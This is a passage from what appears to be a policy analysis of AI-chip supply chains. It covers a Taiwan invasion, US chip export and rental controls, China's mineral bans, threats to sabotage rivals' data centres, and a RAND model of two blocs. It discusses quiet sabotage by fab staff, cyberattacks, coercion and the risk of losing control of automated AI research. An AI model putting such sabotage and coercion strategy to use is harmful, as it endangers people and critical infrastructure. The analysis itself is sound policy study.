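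If the plants did keep working and China got half of TSMC's advanced output, in line with Liberman's rule of thumb, it would have more than five times what Huawei and SMIC can make at home. The chips would also be better.

Brooks's argument suggests it would get far less. ASML would presumably stop servicing its machines at once, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable those in Taiwan. Fighting or a power cut could ruin the wafers already in production. If an advanced wafer takes about twelve weeks to make, roughly 750,000 would be unfinished in TSMC's Taiwanese plants on the day of the invasion.

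The staff of a chip factory could also do great damage without openly resisting. If a chip goes through 1,000 steps that must all succeed, a 99.99% success rate at each step means about 90% of the chips will work. At 99.9%, only 37% will work, and at 99.5%, fewer than 1% will. A guard can see that a miner has stopped digging, but would find it very hard to tell a careless adjustment from a deliberate one.

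Even working plants would add little to China's supply of AI chips at first, because China would have very little high-bandwidth memory to pair with the extra processors. Micron makes some of this memory in Taiwan, but South Korea would almost certainly stop selling it to China.

The machines might be more useful to study. Chinese engineers could take apart extreme ultraviolet machines, which nobody will sell to China, and question their operators. That could speed up China's effort to build its own. They would learn less about the practical skills of ASML's technicians and suppliers in Europe, and less still if somebody had wrecked the machines first.

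China might also try to bargain. Brooks noted that a conqueror who captures production of a vital component that few others make may have some power over the companies that need it. He expected that power to be short-lived, because multinationals were spreading their orders among several suppliers. AI companies, however, depend almost entirely on TSMC. If the captured plants still worked, China could therefore offer their processors in exchange for memory, parts and servicing. American companies would badly want the processors, but their government would have strong reasons to forbid a trade that supplied its main rival.

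Both sides would lose heavily in a war over Taiwan. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that such a war would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its output, in the first year. Taiwan's output would fall by 40%, China's by almost 17% and America's by nearly 7%. A blockade without a war would reduce China's output by about 9% and America's by about 3%. These are rough guesses, because neither event has a close precedent.

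If an invasion of Taiwan stopped chip production there, the United States would lose far more AI chips than China, because it gets most of its processors from Taiwan, while American export controls already keep China from buying the best ones. A Chinese government that cared about AI above all might therefore see some advantage in an invasion even if it captured nothing usable. The invasion would deprive the United States of chips but leave China as short of them as before. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

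### What an AI lead would change

The arguments so far assume ordinary weapons and ordinary managers. Aschenbrenner and others who expect superintelligence to be decisive in war think the leading state could soon overpower anyone. Some analysts worry that AI might find an enemy's missile submarines or create an impenetrable missile defence. A rival could then no longer protect itself or its allies with nuclear weapons, and the leading state might be able to get lithography machines just by demanding them. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence were behind them. Others think spies would soon copy any advantage. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people may be as poorly placed to settle the matter now as gorillas would be to work out how humans could defeat them.

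Better AI could also weaken Brooks's argument. It might run a captured plant with little help from the engineers, detect a single bad adjustment among a thousand steps, and find substitutes for some of the missing chemicals, but it would still need someone to make the spare parts. A threat that kept ASML working would therefore be much more useful to a coercer than occupying its factory, because the staff and suppliers would stay in place. AI would help a coercer most if it made threats credible enough that they didn't have to be carried out.

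Hacking looks like the cheapest threat, since it needs no new weapons factories. A state could switch off a supplier's power grid and offer to restore it in exchange for chips. But an attack on Taiwan's grid would also stop the chip plants the state needed, so the state would have to choose other targets or hope that the threat alone was enough.

Timing is a bigger problem, because a state that is short of chips would need very good AI to force others to hand them over, and it might need those chips to build the AI. If software can improve explosively on the chips the state already has, it will get the AI but will not need more chips to reach superintelligence, though it may still want them to run more copies. If software progress stalls for lack of chips, the state will not get the AI that would have made coercion easy. Coercion can therefore help such a state reach superintelligence only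 if its installed chips are enough for AI of great military value but not for superintelligence.

Even then the chips could arrive late. Suppose a state takes a year after an embargo to develop that AI, and another year to turn the AI's designs into weapons. It then conquers a supplier in two months and restores production in nearly two years, as Japan did with the oil fields. The new chips would arrive in quantity about four years after the embargo began. A successful threat would be much quicker, because a frightened supplier could redirect its next shipment within weeks.

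A state that is already behind would be threatening a supplier while its rival had more chips and probably better AI. The rival could protect the supplier or make a threat of its own, so coercion is a poor plan for the state that is behind. AI-backed coercion is therefore most likely to be available first to the state with the most compute, which needs it least. The United States could still find it useful if an ally stopped selling.

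### Resources that nobody owns

A state with a lead might not need to take resources from others. In his Forethought article on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson considers resources that nobody has claimed, such as the high seas and, above all, the sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth. If a country could collect the rest, and had enough raw materials to use it, its output might rise about a billionfold, and it would dominate the world economy.

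Davidson leaves open whether a moderate lead would be enough. A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of the new resources in space, especially if other countries saw what was at stake, leaving its share unchanged. It would do better if the first to arrive could shut out the rest, or if it could convince other countries that it would respect their sovereignty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but other countries would find it hard to enforce against a state that far ahead.

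Davidson is more confident that claiming resources could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country has 90% of world output because its technology is better. Once technology approaches its limits, other countries will catch up and the lead will shrink. But if the country has claimed 90% of the solar system's energy by then, it will keep its share of output even after everyone has the same technology.

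To collect energy on that scale, a state would need enormous numbers of rockets and solar collectors, and the factories to make them, so it would have to solve its supply problems on Earth first.

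## Whether a rival can withhold or destroy the inputs

A rival can stop a state from buying new chips, cut off its access to chips it rents abroad, or damage the chips in its own data centres. If the state's AI can improve explosively on the chips already installed, a ban on sales comes too late, and only damaging those chips would stop the improvement. If automated research stalls without new chips, a ban on sales may be enough.

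The United States has restricted China's purchases of AI chips since 2022 and its rentals of them since November 2026. No state is known to have sabotaged another's AI research, so there is much less evidence on sabotage than on these restrictions.

### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the American government barred sales to China of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100, and of the machines for making such chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips and fell just under the limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for one of its language models. In October 2023 the government barred those chips too, and Nvidia designed the H20. Controls on high-bandwidth memory followed in December 2024.

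After that, the policy wavered. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a worldwide licensing system the Biden administration had issued in January. The Trump administration also required a licence for the H20 that spring, then approved sales in the summer in return for 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

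Chinese companies could rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires a data centre outside the United States to get a licence before giving a company with a Chinese parent more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power. The rule can also apply to chips that were in place before it, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Some operators that already rent to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported. Exporters also need licences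 to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion.

China has therefore never faced a complete embargo. At every stage it could still buy weaker chips, rent better ones or smuggle them.

### The shortage in China

Prices are the best sign that Chinese developers are short of chips. In one month of 2026, a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that sold for about $600,000 elsewhere fetched $2.8 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Buyers who pay nearly five times the usual price must expect to gain a lot from a few more chips, as they would if chips were a binding constraint.

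Chinese AI developers say much the same. At a conference in January 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai (also called Zhipu), said the gap with the United States might be widening. Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies a 20% chance or less of overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips* reported Lin's complaint that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's computing power, while American companies could devote a massive amount to research. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) cited one analyst who suspected that the speakers were lobbying their own government to allow imports of Nvidia's H200 chips.

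DeepSeek's complaint is harder to dismiss as lobbying, because it appears in a list of its own model's weaknesses. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the model performed comparably to OpenAI's GPT-5 on reasoning tests, about four months after GPT-5 came out. But it knew less about the world than the leading American models, which the company put down to having used less computation in training. (That is also a more flattering explanation than bad design.)

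China's chip shortage is partly due to a lack of money. Analysts at UBS estimated that China's leading internet companies made about $57 billion in capital investments in 2025, roughly a tenth of what their American counterparts spent. Even without export controls, Chinese firms would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones.

The November rule has a more specific effect on Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, which rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a single unnamed person as saying that Moonshot expects this six-month interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. The same person said that computing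 power available inside China could not fill the gap. If each release takes a fixed amount of computation, the forecast implies that Moonshot would lose at least half of its capacity.

Moonshot is an extreme case. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that it and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other developers do. Z.ai's next large model is also late, but a source blamed part of the delay on American companies stopping Z.ai from training on their models' answers. Shortages had also begun before the rule. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's users ran into limits on its chat service from 15 November. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the founder of a company that only builds products on existing models told AFP that such companies have hardly noticed the new rule.

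ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates the rule's effect on China as a whole. In its model, Chinese companies rent abroad about a fifth of all the AI compute they use, and about a third of the compute they use in clusters large enough to train leading models. For each tenth of the rented compute that the rule actually stops, China's supply for such training would fall a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. The rule would therefore have to stop somewhat more than half of the rented compute to cause a six-month delay.

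These figures are uncertain. Days earlier, ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* had put the rented share of all Chinese AI compute at two-fifths. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected the share to be a quarter by the end of 2026. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, and it exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos to show. According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is probably the main customer of the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, so a generous reading of that exemption could weaken the rule considerably.

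### How China has kept up

Chinese models have stayed closer to American ones than the difference in hardware would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that China has received about a seventh as much of the AI compute added since 2022 as the United States has. The production function from the discussion of automated researchers gives a rough estimate of how much this should have slowed China. With equal weights on compute and labour, ρ at 0 and equal numbers of researchers, China would progress at 38% of the American pace. After three years of working separately, it would have been nearly two years behind. DeepSeek's model was about four months behind on reasoning tests, though further behind on knowledge and complex tasks.

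Compute may matter less than that calculation assumes. But Chinese developers have not been working separately, and they have had more chips than official trade alone would have given them.

Smuggling accounts for some of the difference. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that over 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips has reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). American agencies are investigating suspected diversion by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department opened its case in 2024, but Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed until June 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Even so, industry insiders quoted in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* say clusters built from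 smuggled chips fall far short of what Chinese developers need for training.

Rented chips probably mattered more for the best models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, also saves computation, because the weaker model benefits from expensive training that somebody else paid for. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible. Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 owes its performance to distillation. One of Reuters' sources said the company had since begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because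 Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use.

Chinese developers have also become more efficient. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that a base model with 284 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) beat its 671-billion-parameter predecessor on most tests. Z.ai says its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times as large. A smaller model does not necessarily take less computation to train, but it takes less to run, which helps a company that is struggling to serve its customers. DeepSeek also built a version with 1.6 trillion parameters, which did better still on most reasoning and coding tests. The company seems to have used efficiency to get more from a large model rather than to replace one.

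Automated researchers should be good at finding efficiency gains, perhaps far better than DeepSeek's staff. Distillation is much less dependable because it requires access to a rival's stronger model, and a rival close to superintelligence might not sell access to its best system. Distillation would also do little to help a state surpass the model it copies. China's record since 2022 is therefore good evidence that a state with few chips can follow closely, but poor evidence that it could lead.

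Experience with the controls also doesn't show what happens when automated AI researchers and their experiments need the same chips. A government could end Alibaba's chip shortage by ordering the company to serve fewer customers, but it could not end a shortage of this kind by decree.

A ban on rentals is harsher than a ban on sales in one respect, because it takes away chips that researchers are already using. If China lost a third of the compute available for frontier research on the day it automated that research, Davidson and Houlden's equation implies that software would improve about a fifth more slowly. That slowdown would not prevent an explosion, but it could decide a close race.

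### China's controls on minerals

China has restricted mineral exports much as the United States has restricted chip exports. In August 2023 it began to restrict exports of gallium, which is used in power electronics and radio chips, and then germanium. China makes about 99% of the world's basic gallium. Gallium prices rose sharply and buyers scrambled for other sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. In December 2024, in retaliation for new American chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It placed export controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, and in October it announced far broader controls that also covered certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology.

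The ban pushed American firms towards suppliers in Europe and Southeast Asia (Sharma, 2025, *China lifts gallium, germanium export curbs to US amid trade thaw*). The price of germanium rose from a little over $1,000 a kilogram at the start of 2023 to almost $5,000 by September 2025, according to the Financial Times. The shortage of rare-earth magnets did more visible harm, forcing Ford to close a car plant in Chicago for a week in May 2025.

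No AI company or leading chipmaker is known to have stopped production for the same reason, and the world's stock of AI compute tripled that year. AI supply chains use small amounts of these minerals, and a company that sells an AI chip for tens of thousands of dollars can afford five times the normal price for a few grams of metal. A complete cut-off lasting several years might have been much worse, but China has never imposed one on every buyer.

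China's restrictions on mineral exports affected American policy more than they affected American AI. In May 2025 the American government began to require licences for sales of chip design software to China. It dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports to American firms. The Congressional Research Service describes this exchange. The magnet shortage mainly hurt carmakers, but China used it to get better access to chip design software. As part of a truce that autumn, the United States also suspended for a year a rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones.

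China has extended its side of the truce, but only until January 2027. Its October 2025 measures were due to return in November 2026, but on 9 November the government extended the pause until 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. On 24 November it extended the separate pause on its ban on critical mineral exports to the United States until 27 January. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported that ordinary licensing continues, as does a ban on exports to American military users.

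China extended its pause on the minerals ban for the second time five days after the American rule on rented chips took effect. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China's commerce ministry had said the rule violated understandings between the two presidents and had warned of countermeasures. For now, China evidently prefers to keep the ban as a threat. The threat works by making an American government worry about car and missile production, but a government that believed superintelligence was a year away might let the car plants close.

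### The threat of sabotage

Export controls and mineral bans do not affect the chips already in a rival's data centres. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues think states will threaten those chips directly. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

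Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state that sees its rival getting close to superintelligence. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it controls its AI, and everyone is in danger if it loses control, so the state would rather stop the project in either case. They think it could, because AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect. The state could start with covert interference, move to open cyberattacks, and finally use missiles, though they think missiles would probably be unnecessary. Since every government knows this, they argue, none should expect to complete a bid for dominance, and so none should attempt one.

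Fully automated AI research is one of their greatest fears. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year, and they think people who pushed the process as fast as it could go would very probably lose control of it. A rival might therefore want to step in when automation begins rather than wait for superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that putting data centres deep underground, the obvious defence, would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and that the centres would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff. They don't want states to try, and suggest an understanding about data centres similar to the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. They also want governments to build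 the centres far from cities and to make clear in advance how they would escalate.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than the name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. A state trying to deter AI research threatens to attack first, and it has to decide for itself when its rival's research has gone too far, even though the rival works in private and may describe the research as ordinary business.

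Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy raises this objection, among others, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which draws on critics at RAND, at his own institute and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and on a reply by Hendrycks and Khoja. He considers a case where the United States leads and China is considering sabotage. Because AI improves gradually, the United States could keep adding a little more computing power without ever giving China a clear reason to act. But he notes that vague threats can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is more careful than it would be if NATO countries never fired. China could also begin with minor sabotage to show where its limits were, but that takes time, and an intelligence explosion might leave only a few months for it.

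Another objection is that China would be afraid of starting a war with a nuclear power. Delaney answers that governments will take enormous risks to keep their independence. History only partly supports this. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

China might also expect to catch up by stealing the American models, which would make sabotage unnecessary. Delaney notes that China may have too few chips to compete even with the same models. If so, American export controls have the side effect of giving China a stronger reason to attack the data centres, because they make theft less useful.

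Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to be left almost powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together these give about a 25% chance of the outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues predict. But a rival that only wants to gain time does not need the United States to back down, and the chance of the delay alone is 42%. These figures rest on one person's guesses, which Delaney treats as largely independent. The rule on rented chips carries far less risk of war, and ChinaTalk expects it to set China's computing power back by roughly six months.

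The best-known sabotage of a weapons programme caused only a limited delay. Around 2009, the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran made its own centrifuges, so it was able to replace them soon afterwards. A state that can't make or import advanced chips would have much more trouble recovering.

### Denial after research is automated

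Automated research makes an embargo on new chips less effective to the extent that better software can replace them. It also makes sabotage harder to time. A rival can spot the construction of a giant data centre from space, but an intelligence explosion on existing chips need not involve any construction. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, the rival would have less than six months to notice, convince its leaders and act. If progress slows instead, because r is below 1 or experiments run short of compute, the rival may have years.

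Automation puts more of a state's research capacity inside its data centres. When people do the research, losing a data centre stops their experiments, but they can keep thinking and move to another site. When the researchers are automated, an attack on the chips that run them stops the thinking as well. The leading sites are also few and large. ChinaTalk finds that three data centres in Johor hold about 94% of the foreign compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese customers.

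A careful state keeps copies of its models elsewhere, so destroying its chips does not destroy what the researchers have learned, and it can restart the models on any chips that survive. The damage then depends on how quickly the state can get more chips. Suppose two states each lose half their chips. One has suppliers that keep delivering at a rate that would have made its original stock grow 2.6-fold in a year, and it has somewhere to put the new chips, so it replaces the lost ones in about five months. The other is under embargo and can replace its losses only with chips from its own factories, which may take years. Export controls and sabotage are therefore much more effective together than alone.

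The timing of the attack also matters. In Eth and Davidson's example with r at 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. A state that then lost nine-tenths of its chips could still do three times as much with the remaining tenth as it could with all of them at the start. By Davidson and Houlden's equation, its research would slow to about a quarter of its pace before the attack, but it would keep most of what it had gained. The same attack on the first day would have left it with a tenth of its capacity and no software gains to offset the loss.

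Better software also lets a state spread serious research across a larger number of smaller sites, which are harder to find. This is less efficient because chips in different places exchange data more slowly, but AI researchers might reduce that inefficiency too. The leading state will probably also have the best AI for finding weaknesses in its own systems, so a rival's hackers may have less success over time. Missiles would still work against any large site the rival could locate, but using them would mean openly attacking a state that may have nuclear weapons.

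## What happens when both rivals face shortages

Every state lacks something that advanced AI needs, so two rivals may well run short at the same time. A shortage that holds both back can still change which one leads. Suppose two states could each use 100 units of high-bandwidth memory a year, and one has twice as much money to spend on it. If the world's factories make 200 units, both states get all they need and the richer one gains nothing from its extra money. If the factories make only 90 units and both states spend their whole budgets, the richer state gets 60 and the poorer one 30. The richer state then has 40 fewer units than it could use, but twice as many as its rival.

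A shortage affects the race even if it slows both states equally. If one state is a year from superintelligence and its rival is eighteen months away, halving their pace means they will take two years and three years instead, so the lead grows from six months to a year. But the rival also gets an extra year to steal the leader's software or attack its data centres before the leader finishes.

*First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) lists getting scarce inputs before rivals do as one of the three main advantages of moving first. AI companies are now competing for inputs this way. Memory makers give priority to AI customers, who care less about price, according to *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* (Sharma, 2026). By May 2026, technology companies were offering to pay for production lines at SK Hynix, according to TechCentral's *Hyperscalers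 ate my next computer*. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that companies that rent out computing power want multiyear contracts and larger down payments, and that the price of renting an H100 for a year has risen 60% in twelve months.

All of this favours buyers with money, but only if sellers are allowed to sell to them, so China could outbid most of the world for memory and still not get it.

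### A model of two blocs

Sytsma built his model for RAND to find out when an economic lead in AI fades and when it reinforces itself. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them. The technology gap, T, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, D, is how much more AI the leader uses in its economy, and the hardware gap, H, is how much more hardware it has for running AI. Each gap is the logarithm of the leader-to-follower ratio, so zero means the blocs are level, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means about a hundred times as much.

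The leader begins with a head start that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. After that, the gaps change according to three equations:

dT/dt = sT + u · min(D, H)

dD/dt = qT − mD − k · max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = vY − nH

In the technology equation, s is positive if better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it, and negative if the follower copies faster. The term with u represents what the leader learns from using AI widely. It contains the smaller of D and H because a bloc learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run.

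In the deployment equation, better technology leads to wider use at rate q, and the follower catches up at rate m. If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, the k term reduces its use. In the hardware equation, Y is the income gap. Extra income buys extra hardware at rate v, while the follower reduces the lead at rate n by building its own.

Income depends on how quickly investors pay for the ordinary buildings and equipment that go with better technology. If they pay quickly, Y = T + D. If they pay slowly, Y = 0.3C + 0.7(T + D), where C is the gap in ordinary capital, which takes years to close. In both formulas, H replaces D when hardware is short, which makes four cases in total.

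| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware limits use |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | The lead grows if better AI and wider use strengthen each other faster than the follower copies | The lead grows if income buys hardware, and hardware brings experience, faster than the follower catches up |
| Capital adjusts slowly | The same condition, but income takes longer to reflect better technology | The same loop, with capital from past income adding to it after a delay |

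Suppose the leader's AI is so good that it would use ten times as much of it as the follower does, but it has only twice the hardware. It can then use only about twice as much AI, so it earns less and learns less than it otherwise would. But it is still richer than the follower and can spend the difference on more hardware. When s is negative and capital adjusts quickly, the lead grows in the end if

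u · v > |s| · (n − v)

If a technology lead would halve in about five years with nothing to sustain it (s = −0.14), and u is 0.5 and n is 0.2, the lead grows when v is above about 0.044. When v is 0.1, the top of Sytsma's range, a leader with twice the follower's income widens its hardware lead by about 7% a year before erosion, and the gaps eventually double every six or seven years. When v is 0.02, the gaps halve every twelve years.

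Sytsma matches the top of that range to a wartime effort that puts 10% of a bloc's output into AI infrastructure. According to TechCentral, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about $725 billion on it in 2026. That is a little over 2% of American output, or a v near 0.02 on Sytsma's scale. At that level, the lead in this example shrinks. The companies may struggle to spend much more, since forecasters expected their combined free cash flow to fall from its usual $45 billion to about $4 billion in the third quarter.

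Sytsma calls this loop a hardware "moat", but in his model a lead can survive a shortage and rarely gains from one. If hardware were plentiful in the same example and m were also 0.2, the lead would grow whenever q was above 0.056. Sytsma's range for q runs from 0 to 1, so the leader would usually do better with plentiful hardware. The memory example works differently because every unit the richer state buys is one the poorer state can't have, whereas the model has no fixed supply that the two blocs must share.

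### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run and drawing the model's values at random from wide ranges. The blocs converged in about 21% of runs. In about 51%, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. In the other 28%, the lead was still growing at the end, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

A longer head start mostly made the diverging runs more extreme and hardly changed how many runs converged. When capital adjusted quickly, the share of runs that reached the hundredfold gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one.

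Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing AI progress, meaning a positive s. Another 80 (4%) reached it through hardware reinvestment. Just two relied only on the loop between better AI and wider use, because wider use tends to run into a hardware limit. The median time to the gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 without, according to Sytsma's summary.

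So the results depend mainly on s, which Sytsma allowed to be as high as 0.5 a year. He began with AI software that doubles in efficiency every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. He assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, a figure within Eth and Davidson's scenarios, so that a leader who alone had automated would gain an extra (4 − 1) × 1.4 a year. He counted half of this as improving technology in general, and guessed that a quarter of the advantage would survive copying:

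0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

He rounded this down to 0.5. Using this figure in the equation is doubtful. The 0.53 is the speed at which the leader pulls ahead, whatever the size of its lead, but the equation multiplies s by the existing lead, T. The two agree only when T is 1, which means the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When T is 3, the leader pulls ahead three times as fast in the equation. The equation therefore turns a steady advantage into an accelerating one. The original advantage would also mostly disappear once the follower automated its own research.

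Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The more effective policy, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its building of hardware. The strong version prevented the hundredfold gap in 11.5% of runs with self-reinforcing progress and 92.8% of runs without it. When it failed, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing progress and 6.9 years without. Keeping the leader's AI out of foreign markets did much less. Even the strong version of that policy prevented the gap in only 0.8% of runs with self-reinforcing progress and 19.3% of runs without.

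Denial worked better when the follower acted early. Even when progress was self-reinforcing, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower started well before the gap reached fivefold. Because the state that is behind is the one denying resources, the closest real examples are China's mineral controls rather than American chip controls.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

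These percentages depend on the range of s that Sytsma sampled, so they are not probabilities. He drew s evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of his runs had self-reinforcing progress from the start, and under his equations all of those runs diverge. If only a tenth of the runs had it and everything else stayed the same, about 13% of runs would reach the hundredfold gap, and self-reinforcing progress would account for about 61% of those.

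The figures for denial are no more reliable. The strong package lowers s by 0.06, which makes s negative only if it started in about the lowest eighth of its positive range. A package that lowered s by 0.3 would presumably succeed far more often. The 92.8% figure also comes from only about 80 runs.

How much denial would reduce s depends on whether AI research needs chips, which the model can't be used to determine. Sytsma set the direct effect of hardware on technology to zero because it is hard to separate from the effects of use and income. In the model, hardware therefore improves the leader's AI only by letting the leader use more AI. The model leaves out the possibility that a laboratory's automated researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

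Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower during a pause in AI development. In the model, research needs compute, and quadrupling the compute doubles the pace. The follower starts six months behind, and copying the leader accounts for 81% of its progress at first. If the leader halts, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because there is less left to copy as it gets closer. A follower that starts six months behind with as much compute as the leader takes 4.4 months.

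Gan wrote about a leader that halts on purpose, but a leader halted by a shortage would be in much the same position if its rival could continue. If the shortage halted both, the gap between them would stay the same.

Compute matters in Gan's model, but copying matters more. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the 12 months, while halving the rate at which it copies adds 2.9. These figures come from a scenario that probably makes the follower too weak. At the same level of capability, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace, which under Gan's rule corresponds to less than 2% of the leader's compute. Under the same rule, the chips China has received since 2022 would let its research run at 38% of the leader's pace.

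Sytsma's hundredfold gap also assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. In an appendix he relaxes this assumption and finds that an extreme gap is still possible, but he discusses only elasticities of substitution above 1. At the much lower elasticity between tasks that Jones and Tonetti prefer, even infinitely productive cognitive labour would raise output by less than a fifth. A hundredfold gap would then require machines that could also do nearly all physical work.

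Treating hardware as a single quantity is a more serious problem when both rivals face shortages, because they are usually short of different things. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) sketch a qualitative model in which chips, electricity, water and skilled workers each have their own delay, and each state can try to damage the other's supplies. A state with plenty of chips can grow for a while and then run out of electricity to run them. The United States is closer to that position, while China is closer to having enough electricity but too few chips. In Sytsma's hardware equation, the leader's extra income starts to widen its hardware lead at once, but a real American company with the same income might still wait two and a half years for an electrical transformer.

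Sytsma also leaves out third countries and alliances, although Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands can decide whether a superpower is able to buy chips. In Davidson's Forethought article on outgrowing the rest of the world, the size of the whole trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. Sytsma assumes a constant rate of copying, but notes that if the follower copied faster as the gap widened, the lead could be very large but finite instead of growing endlessly.

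### Research skill without inputs, and inputs without skill

Sytsma's simulations never put the leader behind in hardware, so they don't cover a state with better AI and fewer chips. His equations still give a rough idea of what such a state would need. Suppose it has a tenth of its rival's hardware, hardware limits how much AI it can use, and capital adjusts quickly. Suppose also that s is 0.25, the middle of the positive part of its range, and that the other values are near the middle of theirs (u = 0.5, v = 0.05 and n = 0.24). The state then pulls ahead in the long run only if its AI starts out about ten times as good as its rival's. Otherwise its technology lead disappears, because the rival earns more and learns more from running more AI.

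If AI improves little through wide use, with u at 0.1, the state needs AI only about 1.7 times as good. With u back at 0.5 and s at 0.1, the middle of its whole range, it needs AI about 25 times as good. If progress is not self-reinforcing, with s at −0.1, it needs AI more than 200 times as good. So research skill can make up for a severe shortage of hardware if progress is strongly self-reinforcing, but hardly at all if it isn't. Nobody has good evidence on u, which Sytsma let vary from 0 to 1.

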